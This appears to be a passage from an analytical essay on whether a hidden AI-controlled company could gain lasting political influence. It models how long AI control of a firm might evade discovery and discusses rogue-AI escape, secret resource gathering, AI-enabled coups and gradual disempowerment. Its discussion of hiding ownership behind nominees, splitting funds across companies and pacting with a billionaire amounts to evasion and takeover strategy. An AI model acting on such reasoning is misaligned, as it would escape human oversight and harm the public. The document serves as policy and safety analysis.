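The tobacco industry kept some of its influence even after its deception was exposed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the industry's decades-long campaign as an example of economic power shaping both government policy and public attitudes. In the 1990s, leaks and lawsuits revealed that cigarette companies had known about dangers they denied. The companies paid large settlements and had to accept new rules, but they stayed in business. Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, spent $17.2 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and ranked seventeenth in Legis1's table. Tobacco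 growers, shop owners, shareholders and the states that collected tobacco taxes would all have lost money if the companies had closed.

Fewer people would depend on an AI-controlled company, because software lowers a business's costs partly by replacing employees. Even if the company deliberately hired 2,000 people in a committee chair's district, the chair could protect those jobs without protecting the AI once its control was exposed, for example by asking a court to sell the business to a human owner.

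Officials may be reluctant to offend an organisation that could hire them later. The Chamber used almost 150 lobbyists in 2024, of whom 56 were former federal officials, according to Washington Examiner's *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024*. This does not show that any of them did the Chamber a favour while in office. An official hoping for such a job would want an employer likely to exist in five years, and an unknown LLC could offer little assurance of that. Despite its hiring and spending, even the Chamber was on "thin ice" with Republicans, according to the same article.

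### How long could an AI stay hidden?

Exposure would put all these gains at risk, so the value of a political budget depends on how long the AI can hide its control of the company. If the chance of discovery is the same each year, *h*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of staying hidden for *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. With *h* at 20 per cent, AI control would remain undetected at about half of these companies after three years and about 11 per cent after ten.

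The 20 per cent is an assumption. Nobody has measured *h*, and any company that hid successfully would be missing from the data.

More spending could raise *h* by bringing more people close to the company. Suppose each person who could notice the AI has a 2 per cent chance per year of noticing it and telling somebody. If *k* such people act independently, *h* is 1 − 0.98ᵏ.

| People who might notice | Chance of discovery per year | Still hidden after 5 years | Still hidden after 10 years |
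|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 74% | 55% |
| 11 | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

An AI-controlled company that spent $1 million a year might need only a nominee, an accountant and a lobbyist. At $1 billion a year, it would probably need more than 50 people. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, hired 42 outside lobbying firms in 2025 on a budget of $47.7 million. But most people who worked for an AI-controlled company would never see how it made decisions, so each person's chance of noticing the AI could be far below 2 per cent.

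The simple formula may also underestimate how many companies stay hidden. Suppose half of all AI-controlled companies hide well, with a 5 per cent chance of discovery each year, and half hide badly, with a 35 per cent chance. The average chance is still 20 per cent in the first year, but about 31 per cent of the companies would remain hidden after ten years, because nearly all the survivors would be good at hiding. The chance of discovery could also fall over time as a company built up years of ordinary tax returns, or rise as investigators got better AI tools.

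An AI could divide its money among five companies. If each had a 20 per cent chance of discovery per year, independent of the rest, there would be a 43 per cent chance that at least one was still hidden after ten years. But the companies might share a lawyer, a bank or a nominee, so that discovering one exposed all five. In that case, their chance of staying hidden through the first year would be 33 per cent.

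Discovering that an AI controlled the company would not automatically let the government take its money, since much of its political spending could be legal. Prosecutors would need to find a violation, such as a false statement to a bank about who owned the company. In the meantime, the bank might close the company's account, lobbyists might drop it as a client, and nonprofits might return its gifts.

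If a court seized the company's assets, the company could no longer pay its staff, its lobbyists or its cloud computing bills. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI cannot run without computing power, so seizure could stop the AI unless a copy of it had separate funds. Seizure would not repeal a law the company had helped to pass, or remove a legislator its money had helped to elect.

### The conflict between growing and hiding

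Yampolskiy and LoPucki expect wealth to turn into political power and say little about what might prevent this. Hadshar's argument in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is more careful and mainly concerns people who control advanced AI. Hadshar thinks some actors could become so rich that they "can easily influence or bypass existing institutions", but also that existing laws and institutions might hold. The wealth Hadshar has in mind is far larger than any of the three budgets. No company today earns 1 per cent of world GDP, and $1 billion is less than 0.001 per cent of it. Evidence that $1 billion a year could not buy a general shield would therefore not refute Hadshar's argument.

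An escaped AI would first have to become that rich without anyone noticing. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a forum post by avturchin, argues that it would struggle to do so. It would need to hide, improve itself, and gather resources such as money and computing power. Gathering resources would make it more visible, and so would the large training runs it needs to improve itself. If it avoided both, it would fall behind other AI systems whose owners let them use as much computing power as they like. It could alternate between hiding and growing, but that would slow it down.

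A commenter replied that AI is not hard to train in secret, since companies such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines have revealed nothing about their training runs. avturchin accepted this but answered that the data centres serving such companies presumably know who their customers are. Similarly, a company that spends money on politics can easily keep its reasons for supporting a bill to itself, but its bank, its lobbyists and the super PACs it gives to need to know that it exists.

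A larger political budget would make the company harder to hide, because it would require larger profits. If the company spent a tenth of its profits on politics, a budget of $1 million a year would require profits of $10 million, which thousands of unremarkable businesses earn. A $1 billion budget would require $10 billion, which would make the company one of the most profitable in the country. Journalists would want to interview its founder, competitors would study how it worked, and tax officials would examine its accounts. This is a reason to expect a limit on hidden political spending, but we don't know what the limit is, because the post offers no data on how quickly anyone would notice a growing AI business.

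avturchin thinks an AI would do better to make a pact with a billionaire who owns an AI company. A billionaire could donate under their own name and meet any senator in person. But if the billionaire could overrule the AI, the company would not be AI-controlled. If the billionaire could not, the AI's secret would depend on one of the most closely watched people in the world.

Some routes to power would not require political spending. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a few people could seize a government by building secretly loyal AI systems that later take over military or government work. It adds that misaligned AI systems might help with such a coup and then take power themselves. This route depends on getting AI into armies and ministries, so the limits on what money can buy in Congress would do little to prevent it.

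### Could the AI support other companies' causes?

An AI-controlled company could avoid many of these problems by giving money to causes that lawful AI companies already support. Suppose the translation LLC gives $1 million to Leading the Future. The gift would be unlikely to seem strange, because many technology businesses want light regulation of AI. If a reporter later exposed the LLC, the other donors would still want the policy and could keep funding efforts to promote it.

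However, the gift would add less than 1 per cent to what Leading the Future has already received. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, according to POGO. The AI could keep its $1 million and benefit from whatever policies these companies obtained. Keeping the money would also be safer, since the gift would put the LLC's name in a public database.

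The lawful companies might also have different goals from an AI-controlled company. Light regulation of AI developers would not let an AI run a company without human control. Developers sell AI as a product and expect to keep the income from it. If the AI were an escaped copy of a developer's own model, the developer would probably want to recover it or shut it down. A law requiring human control would be a small burden for most developers, and they might support it to reassure the public. The most likely allies against such a law are small businesses that sell companies and bank accounts to AI agents, such as ClawBank and Meow, but even Meow requires a human beneficial owner.

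The AI would also share in the industry's defeats. Stan reports that Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". If reporters then found that an uncontrolled AI had paid for the same campaign, the industry's opponents would have a new argument for regulation.

### Influence without a hidden actor

Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could gain lasting influence through "gradual disempowerment", without any of them scheming or secretly running a company. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and managers delegate more decisions to it because their competitors do. The companies then use their growing profits to persuade governments and the public to favour more AI. Each step makes sense to the people who take it, and there is no false owner for an investigator to find.

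Governments would also have less reason to listen to citizens. They now depend on people to pay taxes, staff the civil service and serve in the army, which gives citizens some leverage even between elections. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the government's work, that leverage would shrink. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and can therefore ignore their people. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems to advise them and write the laws.

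Influence that comes from a government's dependence on a company's continuing tax payments would pass all three durability tests. It would not require a lobbying budget, both parties would need the revenue, and exposure would not weaken it because everyone would already know that AI did most of the work.

Arbel and colleagues, including the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, expect people to keep political control. In their view, voters could tax AI-run companies ("A-corps") and share out the proceeds, ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a record of good behaviour. Courts could confiscate a misaligned A-corp's assets and dissolve it. They also expect A-corps that profit from a stable legal order to help stop those that threaten it.

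The two papers disagree about whether votes still constrain a government that no longer needs its voters' work or taxes. Arbel and colleagues list what voters could do, but do not explain why officials would still obey them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that sharing out AI profits could make matters worse, because citizens who live on government payments have less leverage over the government than citizens who fund it.

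Oil states offer mixed evidence. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth. American voters punished some candidates for their links to AI money in 2026, but those voters still supply most of the country's labour and tax revenue, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if they no longer did. The gradual account also assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies this assumption in several versions of the account.

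Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how large a part they play in lobbying. If both rose for years, and laws became friendlier to AI even when voters elected its critics, that would favour their account over the one Arbel and colleagues give.
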